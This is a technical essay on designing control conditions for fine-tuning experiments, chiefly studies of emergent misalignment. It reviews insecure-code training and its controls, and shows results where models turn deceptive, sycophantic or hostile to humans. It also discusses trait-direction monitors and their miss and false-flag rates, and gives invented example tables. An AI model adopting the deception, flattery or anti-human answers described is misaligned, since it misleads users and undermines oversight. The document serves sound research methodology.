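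They then had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in four of the datasets as lightly as possible. Many of the changes were hard to notice, but models trained on the rewritten answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. The content was nearly the same, so the original answers probably caused more of these problems because they were unlike anything GPT-4o would have written.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found much the same with refusals. They had a small Llama model write new answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one epoch than before training, but further training eventually made it slightly less safe than at the start.

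There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. If the model's own probabilities generate the training answers, the average update at the first step is proportional to

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

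A model fine-tuned on its own sampled answers can learn only the chance variation in them, which it can memorize over repeated epochs. This control therefore tests whether the training process itself does damage, but it does not control for the effects of learning from text written by others.

The neutral data for a value edit should come from the same source as the value data. If GPT-4 wrote the answers that teach kindness, GPT-4 should also write the control answers, to similar questions and in its usual style. If the control used the edited model's own answers instead, any effect of learning to write like GPT-4 would be counted as an effect of kindness.

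A harmless dataset can also shift behavior through what it leaves out. Alpaca contains few examples of a model refusing a dangerous request. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples into it, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. The best mixture removed a little under half of the increase from fine-tuning, so missing refusals are part of the problem but probably not all of it.

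Arora and colleagues found that training models toward positive values made them safer. Their examples came partly from PKU Safe-RLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. Almost any value taught from such data could look protective compared with a control trained on Alpaca, which contains fewer refusals. A fair control needs about as many refusals as the value dataset.

### Matching the recipe

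The value edit and its neutral-data control should start from the same checkpoint, the saved version of the model before the edit. OpenAI's researchers trained a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it on some benign human-written datasets as much as tripled that rate. The extra misaligned answers were mostly of kinds the model already gave. A control that starts from a different checkpoint can therefore amplify different faults than the value edit does.

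The amount of training is as easy to mismatch. The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size (the number of examples per step). Arora and colleagues trained for five epochs on every value, but they had 66,509 pairs for empathy and 637 for violence. At equal batch size, the empathy models took about 104 times as many steps. If empathy had larger side effects than violence, the extra training could explain the difference.

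Two datasets with the same number of examples may contain very different amounts of text, so the number of tokens should match as well. Answer length should be checked separately, because a model trained on short answers tends to give short answers later. Short answers leave less room for an insult or a factual error, so a control trained on them may look safer for a reason unrelated to values.

The learning rate determines how far each step moves the weights. Qi and colleagues found that models trained on Alpaca generally became more harmful with higher learning rates and smaller batches. If a researcher tuned the learning rate for the value edit but left the control at the default, they would count part of the learning rate's effect as spillover from the edit.

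Many studies train only a small adapter instead of the whole model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ scales it. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals compared with training all the weights, but protected less as the dataset grew. Comparing a fully trained value model with a LoRA control would therefore make the value look more harmful than it is.

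Finally, the random seed affects the result even when all else is equal. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. A range of 9 points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between one value run and one neutral run would then have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so an apparent spillover of 10 points could still be chance. Averaging five runs of each would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.5 points.

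### Value models compared with two kinds of control

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, compared value-trained models with the unedited model and with models trained on other data. They trained Llama-2 7B on arguments about social issues to reproduce 154 profiles of human values, each rating the importance of ten values such as power, tradition and hedonism. Most of the profiles came from respondents to the European Social Survey, and 14 were artificial extremes.

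The four other fine-tuned models learned from Alpaca, from Dolly, from a grammar-correction dataset and from Samsum, a set of dialogues with summaries. Choi and colleagues measured toxicity by having each model continue 3,000 sentences ten times and counting the sentences with at least one toxic continuation. For bias, they counted how often models described people from disfavored groups negatively. The value-trained models averaged 30.9% on toxicity and 18.5% on negative descriptions. Subtracting each control gives the spillover in percentage points:

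| Control | Toxicity of control | Spillover | Negative descriptions by control | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 17.0% | +13.9 | 7.6% | +10.9 |
| Alpaca | 4.9% | +26.0 | 15.9% | +2.6 |
| Dolly | 5.9% | +25.0 | 15.5% | +3.0 |
| Grammar | 5.2% | +25.8 | 11.7% | +6.8 |
| Samsum | 17.6% | +13.3 | 22.4% | −4.0 |

Using neutral controls makes the effect of value training look larger for toxicity and smaller for negative descriptions. Training on Alpaca, Dolly or grammar data made the model less toxic, so the increase in toxicity attributed to value training nearly doubles when one of these is the control. The rise in negative descriptions mostly disappears, because every kind of training caused some of it and training on dialogue summarization caused more than value training did. Choi and colleagues describe value-trained models as only slightly riskier than other fine-tuned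 models, which fits the results for negative descriptions but seems too mild for toxicity.

Averaging the four controls and calling the result neutral would be a mistake, because they differ from one another by almost 13 points on toxicity, nearly as much as the value-trained models differ from the unedited one. Some of the variation among the controls may come from answer length. In one published example, the unedited model continued a sentence with a paragraph about a rock band, while the Alpaca, grammar and Samsum models each wrote only "if it's true". Answers that short are seldom toxic, but length can't be the whole explanation, since the Samsum model was as toxic overall as the unedited one. Reporting each model's average answer length would still help.

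The training setups also match only partly. All the models trained for five epochs with the same LoRA settings, but Alpaca has 52,000 examples and the value dataset has 8,000. Each control result comes from a single model, while the value result is an average over 154 models. The subject matter also differs, and training on arguments about contested social issues might make a model more toxic whatever values the arguments express. The arguments themselves were mild, since a toxicity classifier scored only five of more than 8,000 above 50%.

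Choi and colleagues have a better-matched comparison in the same study. All 154 value models were trained with the same recipe but learned different values, so each can serve as a control for the others. The researchers tested how harmful answers varied with the strength of each value. Models trained to value power more highly gave more answers containing hate speech and fewer that violated privacy. A general effect of training could not easily produce this pattern, because it would affect all 154 models similarly.

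Without a neutral control, differences between models are harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues also trained two Gemma-3 models on values. Negative descriptions rose from 6.8% to 19.6% in the 1-billion-parameter model, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Perhaps small models learn values more easily, or perhaps any fine-tuning would have affected the small model more. The comparison with the unedited models cannot distinguish these explanations.

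### When the task is learned and when misalignment appears

Most studies score a model only at the end of training, when it may have learned nothing new for many steps. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether side effects arise in those later steps. They trained 12 open models on code with security flaws, a standard way to produce emergent misalignment, and trained the same models on secure code as the control. Another model scored their completions of 240 sentences from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). One of the sentences was about what the tested model would do to gain influence over humans.

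With two seeds for nearly every model, they had 23 comparisons, and the insecure-code model was significantly more misaligned in seven. For these seven, they went back through the checkpoints to find the last one without a significant difference from the control. They measured how much of the task the model had learned by then as

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{\text{initial security score} - \text{current security score}}{\text{initial security score} - \text{final security score}}$$

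| Model | Seed | Last step without significant misalignment (of 40) | Task learned by then | Misalignment gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% | 1.00 |
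| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 2.06 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of it after 8 steps, so the remaining 32 steps added little to the target effect but greatly increased the side effect. Misalignment may have begun somewhat earlier than the table shows, because a small difference may not be statistically significant.

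Long training mattered in combination with insecure code. The control models trained on secure code for as many steps without becoming equally misaligned. The paper's title could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that too much training was the whole cause.

The result also depends on the subject of the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned. On average, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after only 38.6% of the improvement in training loss, and no model reached 90% before becoming significantly misaligned. This is unsurprising, because the sentences used to measure misalignment include questions about human safety, and a model trained to give reckless medical advice has learned to disregard human safety. The side effect and the target effect overlap here, so no choice of stopping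 point can fully separate them.

Fine-tuning on secure code, the control condition, also changed the models' behavior. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4o answered 75.5% of questions correctly before fine-tuning, 83.0% after training on secure code and 63.5% after training on insecure code. Training on insecure code therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points relative to the original model and by 19.5 points relative to the control. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on secure code did harm. When the instructions mentioned secure or insecure code, the control model gave misaligned answers 60–64% of the time, compared with 36–45% for the insecure-code model whose training was stopped early.

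The control also changed a conclusion about which models are at risk. Models that started out more aligned lost more alignment after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), but starting alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models (a correlation of −0.15, p = 0.50). Well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. Comparing only with unedited models would have made this look like a specific vulnerability to insecure code.

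### Matching by steps, task performance or distance

Because side effects depend so much on when training stops, researchers have to decide what counts as an equal amount of training for the neutral control. They usually match the number of steps, which is easy to arrange and shows what the same training run would have done with other data. However, the same number of steps can change a model by different amounts. Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The retrained model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while its misalignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. Even at the same learning rate, a model changes less when it trains on text it already predicts well.

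Matching by task performance works well for comparing two edits that teach the same value. The researcher trains both models until they express the value equally strongly, then compares their side effects. A model fine-tuned on neutral data isn't taught a value, so it can't be matched this way. The researcher can instead stop the value edit once the target effect levels off and train the control for the same number of steps. This at least prevents extra training that no longer strengthens the target effect from inflating the spillover.

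A third option is to train the control until it has moved as far from the original model as the value edit has. The simplest measure is the distance between the weights, $\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert$, where $\theta_0$ are the original weights. As with the length of a steering vector, equal distances can have unequal effects. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals to changes in one part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that harmless training gradually moves the weights in directions associated with unsafe behavior, and that the size of the change alone is not enough to isolate the loss of safety. Matching on off-target KL instead would remove part of the side effect from the comparison, as it would with steering vectors.

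Suppose fine-tuning on value data for 100 steps lowers a model's refusal rate by 10 points. Fine-tuning on neutral data for 100 steps moves the weights half as far and lowers the rate by 4 points. After 250 steps, the neutral run has moved the weights as far as the value run did and lowered the rate by 8 points. The spillover is therefore 6 points if the researcher matches steps and 2 points if the researcher matches distance. The 4-point difference arises because the value data move the weights further per step. A developer choosing a dataset should include this difference, but a researcher testing whether the value has a special connection with refusals should exclude it. Saving checkpoints throughout both runs allows either comparison without retraining.

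## Training sets that differ only in the answers or framing

A neutral dataset such as Alpaca usually differs from a value dataset in its subjects, format and source of answers, as well as in the values it teaches. A paired training set removes most of these differences because it keeps the value dataset's prompts, subject and format and changes only the answers or the framing.

Most paired sets change the answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. A model trained on the correct health answers and one trained on the wrong health answers both learn to answer health questions in GPT-4o's style, so if only the second gives harmful answers about other subjects, the likely reason is the content of the training answers.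 Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses 24 datasets, with an aligned and a misaligned version for each combination of three subjects and four tasks. Both versions use the same 4,100 training prompts and 400 evaluation prompts.

The alternative is to keep the answers the same and change the purpose stated in the prompt. One model might learn to give reckless medical advice to patients, while another learns to give the same advice to a teacher who wants bad examples for a class. Both models learn the same answers, so any difference between them must come from the prompts.

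These designs also differ in whether the control model shows the target effect. A model trained on sound advice doesn't learn to give reckless advice, so it resembles a neutral control. A model trained on reckless advice framed as being for a class does learn to give it, so researchers can compare side effects at roughly equal target effect.

### Insecure code and its two controls

Betley and colleagues (2025) used both designs in *Emergent Misalignment*, the paper that named the phenomenon. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The trained model's responses to questions unrelated to code included praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice.

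*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' original rates as 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 6% rate is therefore the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general.

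The two controls changed different parts of the training examples:

| Training set | What the user asks for | Code in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary programming help | Flawed |
| Secure code | Ordinary programming help | Safe |
| Educational insecure code | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code |

Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original experiments. The secure-code result suggests that training on code is not enough to cause it, and the educational result suggests that flawed code is not enough either. The remaining possible cause was training the model to give people flawed code without telling them. Betley and colleagues proposed that the educational set is harmless because its answers make sense without assuming bad intentions.

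In the educational set, the user explicitly asks for flawed code and gives a good reason for wanting it, so the model is both following an instruction and serving a good purpose. Separating these two factors would require another set in which users ask for flawed code without giving a reason.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the secure-code set shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code set, although *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as secure answers to the same prompts. If so, the two sets differ in their requests as well as their answers, and fine-tuning on secure code is closer to neutral fine-tuning on programming than to a paired control.

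Even when the prompts are identical, a control set of secure answers can't separate the effect of harmfulness from that of oddness, because insecure code is both harmful and odd, and secure code is neither. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained models on unusual data with no malicious content. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on scatological data, 4.52% were. They cite a rate of 4.01% from another study for training on misaligned code. These rates come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but oddness may account for a good part of what looks like an effect of harmful content. A control for oddness would answer the same programming requests with safe but eccentric code.

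### When the educational control is misaligned too

Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the insecure and educational sets and collected 400 answers to the eight questions from each resulting model. The unedited model gave no misaligned answers, while the insecure-code models gave them 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational models 4.5–8.0% of the time. The spillover from insecure code is therefore 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points relative to the unedited model, but between −6.2 and +0.7 points relative to the educational models.

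These rates come from only eight questions, so the reversed order may be due to chance. But the result does not support the idea that a good purpose removes the misalignment. Nadaf also cites Dickson (2025), a study of open models in which the educational control was significantly more misaligned than the unedited model, though less so than the insecure-code model. In both studies, part of the change from the unedited model also appears when the user has a good reason for wanting the flawed code.

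A more sensitive measurement did find an effect of framing. Nadaf calculated how strongly the first training step would favor misaligned answers over aligned ones on unrelated questions. With identical code in the answers, the insecure framing pushed harder toward misalignment than the educational framing in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The average difference was only about 7% of the push shared by both framings.

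In the same measurement, ordinary chat data pushed more toward misaligned answers than insecure code did (a cosine of 0.0233 against 0.0192), so using chat data as the control would have made insecure code look like the less harmful of the two. The effect of intent was visible only when paired training sets held the code fixed.

The measured misalignment also depends on how researchers ask the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set with seven seeds and, like the original study, found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, the average misalignment rate rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test, so the effect differs a lot between models.

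*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result with a system prompt that only describes the user as teaching a cybersecurity class. The unedited model showed no misalignment under that prompt. The educational models also wrote insecure code about as often as the insecure-code models, so the framing had not stopped them from learning the task.

A stated purpose can confine a side effect to prompts that resemble the training data, and a test that uses only unrelated questions will miss it. Researchers can catch it by also testing every model, including the unedited one, on prompts that imitate the training data's framing.

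### One exception among 104 controls

Domingues and colleagues tested controls on a much larger scale. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and, separately, on a control for each dataset, which gave 104 control models. For 12 of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers. For the insecure-code dataset, they used the secure-code set as the control.

Their benchmark, EMERGE, scores eight kinds of behavior on questions outside the subject of the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a bad behavior before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

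$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, its deception rate has risen by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, so its shift is 0.5. A negative shift means the model improved. The table gives averages over all models and datasets.

| Behavior | Shift after harmful answers | Shift after control answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
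| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Abusive or toxic content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.214 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Overall | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

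For most behaviors, it makes little difference whether the baseline is the unedited model or the control model. For deception, however, the spillover is about a quarter larger when measured against the control, because training on good answers made the control models less deceptive than the unedited ones.

The overall average of −0.023 does not reveal one large outlier among the controls. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, more than the average shift from the harmful datasets. No other control exceeded 0.090. Excluding this model would change the average only slightly, to −0.026.

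Training on secure code gives Ministral a shift of 0.275, so Domingues and colleagues treat general training on code as a possible confound in this one case. Suppose that insecure code gave a shift of 0.40. Subtracting the shift from secure code would leave only 0.125 that the flaws could explain, whereas a comparison with the unedited model would make the full 0.40 look like the effect of insecure code. Even the 0.125 might come from the requests instead of the flaws, because the two sets contain different requests.

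The 0.275 is uncertain because it comes from a single training run. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of capability on average over the harmful datasets, more than any other model, so it may simply be easy to damage. Repeating the run with several seeds would show whether the result is stable. Wang and colleagues generated correct and insecure answers to identical requests for their experiments, and training Ministral on these would show whether the flaws matter.

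Because of this exception, a study of insecure code needs its own control in every model tested, since a clean result in seven models did not predict the result in the eighth. The exception does not show that insecure code is harmless, and it does not cast doubt on the other 12 datasets, whose controls did share their prompts and stayed close to zero in all eight models.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained a secure-code control for every model and found significant misalignment with both seeds in only 2 of their 12 open models. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.97 points better on their ten-point scale after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

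### The paired sets from *Persona Vectors*

Six of the 13 harmful datasets come from *Persona Vectors* by Chen and colleagues (2025), a study of activation directions that represent character traits. Three directly teach a trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination), and the other three contain bad answers about medicine, mathematics and political opinions. Each set of prompts has a normal version with good answers and a trait-inducing version. These datasets are closer to value fine-tuning than insecure code is, because they teach a trait rather than a skill.

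In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the trait-inducing sycophancy and hallucination sets produced average shifts of 0.33 and 0.31 in traits other than the one each set was meant to teach. None of the models trained on the normal versions had a shift above 0.090. The normal versions had the same questions and format, so nearly all of this spillover must come from the answers.

The two sets differed more on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, where the sycophancy models gave misaligned answers 17% of the time and the hallucination models 8%. Models trained on the trait-inducing mathematics set gave misaligned answers to those questions 0% of the time, but the training raised deception by 0.31. A paired control can therefore reveal side effects only on the behaviors that researchers measure.

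Chen and colleagues' results, as Nadaf summarizes them, also suggest that training on one trait can affect others. Movement along a trait direction predicted how fine-tuning would change the model's behavior, but negative traits tended to move together. A rise in the "evil" score after training on flattery would therefore not show that the flattering answers contained anything evil.

### Distance moved and harm done

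Measuring how far training moves a model along such directions takes less work than having a judge read its answers. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a paired set to test whether this distance is a measure of harm.

They started from a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behavior in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a matching story with a safety-conscious narrator for each prompt. For each seed, they drew 1,000 pairs, then trained one copy of each model on the dangerous stories and another on the benign ones. With four models, three seeds and two versions of the stories, this made 24 runs.

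To measure distance, they first built directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They then ran 115 neutral prompts through each model, averaged the activations and recorded the change $\Delta s_t$ along each direction $t$. The distance moved is

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \sqrt{\Delta s_1^2 + \Delta s_2^2 + \dots + \Delta s_7^2}$$

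divided by the length of the original model's average activation.

| Model | Misaligned after dangerous stories | Misaligned after benign stories | Benign distance as a share of dangerous distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 0% | about 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 0% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 0.46% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 0% | about 31% |

The shares for Mistral and Gemma are calculated from the midpoints of the published confidence intervals. The 0.46% is one answer out of about 216. In Llama and Qwen, the benign runs moved the model about two thirds to three quarters as far as the dangerous runs did, but caused almost no measurable harm.

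The distance is a weak indicator of harm partly because squaring and adding the seven changes discards their signs and proportions. A model that becomes much less harmless can have the same distance as one that becomes much more confident. Two Llama runs on other datasets moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. When Nghiem and colleagues kept the seven changes separate to predict misalignment, they got 3.4% for Llama's benign runs and 16.3% for its dangerous ones, a much better separation than the distances give.

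The trait directions also pick up changes that have little to do with the traits. Both versions of the sports data teach a model to tell first-person stories about sports, which probably changes its activations even on neutral prompts. If the confidence direction, for example, partly reflects that style, learning the style will shift the model's measured confidence. Nghiem and colleagues caution against reading the seven directions as separate measures of seven behaviors.

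Harm also doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to movement. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30. Training could lower every score from 95 to 70 without producing any misaligned answers. The scale also differs between models. Llama moved by about 0.41 in its benign runs and gave no misaligned answers, while Mistral moved by about 0.23 in its dangerous runs and 26.4% of its answers were misaligned.

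Nghiem and colleagues also tried a detector based on a single "evil" vector in the style of *Persona Vectors*. On three other datasets, it missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but falsely flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. A large movement along the vector's direction is a good reason to test a model's behavior, but a benign paired run may also produce one.

The benign stories in this experiment are safety-conscious, so they teach caution and are not a neutral control. This hardly affects the misalignment rates, because they can't fall below zero, but it would affect a score that can move in both directions, such as willingness to take risks.

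### Building a paired set for thrift

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to value thrift but worries that this will make its political answers more conservative. The developer needs several thousand questions where money could be relevant, and at least two answers to each.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to answer 6,000 questions in each of three subjects, with a fixed instruction to play a character. The same method could produce a thrift training set and its control. For the thrift set, the instruction would ask for answers that favor saving. For the control, GPT-5 would answer the same questions with an instruction to help without taking a side on saving or spending.

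Take a user who has a week off in June and $2,000, and wants to know what to do:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Thrift | Camp close to home for a few days. Put most of the money into savings, where it will do you more good. |
| Neutral | Decide whether you want rest or activity. June is good for hiking, and beach towns are still fairly quiet. |
| Opposite value | Book the best hotel you can find. Spend all of it, because money is there to be enjoyed. |

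The answers should be about equally long. Nadaf describes a study by Rao and colleagues (2026) in which the good and risky answers in a paired set differed in length. A model that they had misaligned and then realigned seemed to resist being misaligned again. Once they matched the lengths, the resistance disappeared.

Training a control model on the opposite value gives the clearest contrast between the two ends of a trait, but that model has side effects of its own. Some existing datasets include both ends. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) pairs training sets for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism with "light" sets that answer every item the opposite way. *Personality Vector* (2025) uses 10,000 dialogues for the high level and 10,000 for the low level of each of five personality traits.

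Invented results for two off-target behaviors show what can go wrong:

| Model | Conservative answers | Answers with unrequested advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% | 10% |
| Trained on neutral answers | 52% | 12% |
| Trained on thrift | 60% | 30% |
| Trained on the opposite value | 48% | 30% |

Training on thrift makes the model's political answers 8 points more conservative than the neutral control's. The difference is 12 points when the comparison is a model trained to love spending, because that training moved the answers 4 points the other way. The error is larger for unrequested advice. Both values raise it by 18 points over the neutral control, so comparing them with each other shows no spillover.

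A developer who can afford all three training runs can separate the two kinds of effect, much as subtracting a steering vector does. Write $T$, $O$ and $N$ for the scores after training on thrift, the opposite value and neutral answers. Then

$$T - N = \frac{T - O}{2} + \left(\frac{T + O}{2} - N\right)$$

The first term is the effect of which side the model takes, and the bracket is the effect of taking a side at all. For conservative answers, the first term is 6 points and the bracket is 2 points. For unrequested advice, the first term is 0 points and the bracket is 18 points.

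The neutral answers need checking too. GPT-5 may recommend saving even when told not to take a side, and a model trained on those answers would learn some thrift. The developer can catch this by having a judge score the neutral answers for thrift before training and scoring the control model for thrift afterwards. If the control model is noticeably thriftier than the unedited model, it has learned part of the target effect, and comparing against it will understate the spillover.

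## Prompted personas

A model trained to value thrift may become more conservative because thrift and conservatism tend to go together in the text it learned from. A prompted persona can test this explanation. The researcher tells the unedited model to be thrifty, usually in the system prompt, and measures its political answers. If they become as conservative as the trained model's, the shift probably comes with the trait and isn't specific to the training. Random vectors, shuffled-label vectors and neutral fine-tuning can't test this explanation because they aren't meant to make a model thrifty.

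In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered models to write more toxic news summaries, and the summaries also became more negative in tone. Prompting for toxic summaries had the same side effect. Toxic text is usually negative, so the change in tone is weak evidence about the effects of steering itself.

### Does a consequence of the trait count as a side effect?

Suppose an edit for agreeableness raises the share of answers that flatter the user by 20 percentage points, and telling the unedited model to be agreeable raises it by 14. Then about 14 of the 20 points come with agreeableness, however the model is made agreeable.

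A company that deploys the edited model has to count all 20 points, because its users receive all of the flattery. But the persona result suggests that switching from steering to another method would remove at most 6 of them, so the company's main decision is how agreeable the model should be.

Someone comparing editing methods has good reason to subtract the 14 points. Otherwise, methods would score worse for successfully making the model agreeable. A vector too weak to do that would cause no extra flattery and would appear to have the fewest side effects.

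These two positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. A harder objection is that the prompt shows only what this model does by default when it becomes agreeable. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) suggests that models may learn to link warmth with accommodating people because human conversations link them. It proposes training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. If that works, flattery is not a necessary part of the trait. A method that avoided it would then produce less flattery than the prompted persona, which is a negative spillover, and would deserve credit for the difference.

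What counts as a side effect also depends on how the trait is defined. If the judge model scores flattery as agreeableness, then flattery is part of the target effect and no control should remove it.

### Matching on trait strength

A persona that is only slightly agreeable will flatter only slightly. The edited model's flattery will then look specific to the edit, when the model may just be more agreeable than the persona. The researcher therefore has to compare the persona and the edited model at equal trait strength.

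A prompted-persona control starts with several prompts, perhaps ten, that ask for the trait in different words and to different degrees. The prompts must not mention the off-target behavior. "Never contradict the user" would be a poor agreeableness prompt in a study of flattery, because it nearly tells the model to flatter.

Next, the same judge scores the trait in every prompted model and in the edited model at several strengths. Researchers can vary the strength of steering by changing the vector's coefficient, and the strength of fine-tuning by using different checkpoints. With a LoRA adapter, they can also multiply its weight change by a constant after training. *Persona Cartography*, a post about training personality traits into open models, reports that this scales the trait roughly as intended.

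Suppose three prompts produce average agreeableness scores of 35, 52 and 61 out of 100, and three edit strengths produce 48, 60 and 75. The researcher would pair the prompt at 61 with the edit at 60, confirm the match on new questions, and only then measure flattery. The match should cover the whole distribution of scores as well as the average. One model might score about 60 on every answer while the other scores 20 on half of them and 100 on the rest, and flattery may appear mainly in the extreme answers.

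A persona prompt also adds instructions to the input, and these might change the model's behavior whatever they ask for. To separate this effect from the persona, the researcher writes a neutral prompt of the same length, for example about how to format dates and lists, and gives it to both the unedited and the edited model. With invented results:

| Condition | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Unedited model, no prompt | 20% |
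| Unedited model, neutral prompt | 22% |
| Unedited model, agreeable persona | 34% |
| Edited model, neutral prompt | 40% |

The presence of instructions accounts for 2 points, the trait for 12, and something about the edit for the remaining 6.

A prompt meant to be neutral can easily change a model's behavior. *Persona Cartography* trained a control model under instructions not to vary on any of five personality traits. Its rate of apologizing to users who had wrongly challenged it changed almost as much as that of the model trained for agreeableness. Something else in the training may have caused this, but an instruction to be average in every respect could well act as a persona itself, so an instruction about dates is a safer control.

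### Warmth from training and from a prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues used both prompting and fine-tuning to make models warmer, and measured factual accuracy. For the fine-tuning, they had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 responses from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style and told it to keep the content unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and asked the models questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

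Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and by 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the type of question. Training on these conversations was therefore not enough to cause the loss of accuracy.

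To see whether a prompt would do the same, the researchers put the warmth instructions they had given GPT-4o into the system prompts of three unedited models. Accuracy fell again, although by less and not as consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops, which occurred when users stated false beliefs, were 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 points in Llama-70B. (These are worst cases, so they don't show that prompting did more harm than the 11-point average for training.)

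This is good evidence that some of the lost accuracy comes with warmth itself. It is harder to say how much, because Ibrahim and colleagues matched the wording of the instructions across the two methods but not the warmth of the resulting answers. If the prompted models were less warm, that may be why they lost less accuracy.

The study already has the tools to match prompted and fine-tuned models more closely in warmth. Its warmth score compares a text's likelihood after phrases such as "My friend said" with its likelihood after phrases such as "The stranger said", and it works on any answer. For the open models, the researchers saved checkpoints from halfway through the first epoch onward, and warmth rose steeply over the first two epochs. They could score the prompted models and compare each with the checkpoint closest to it in warmth.

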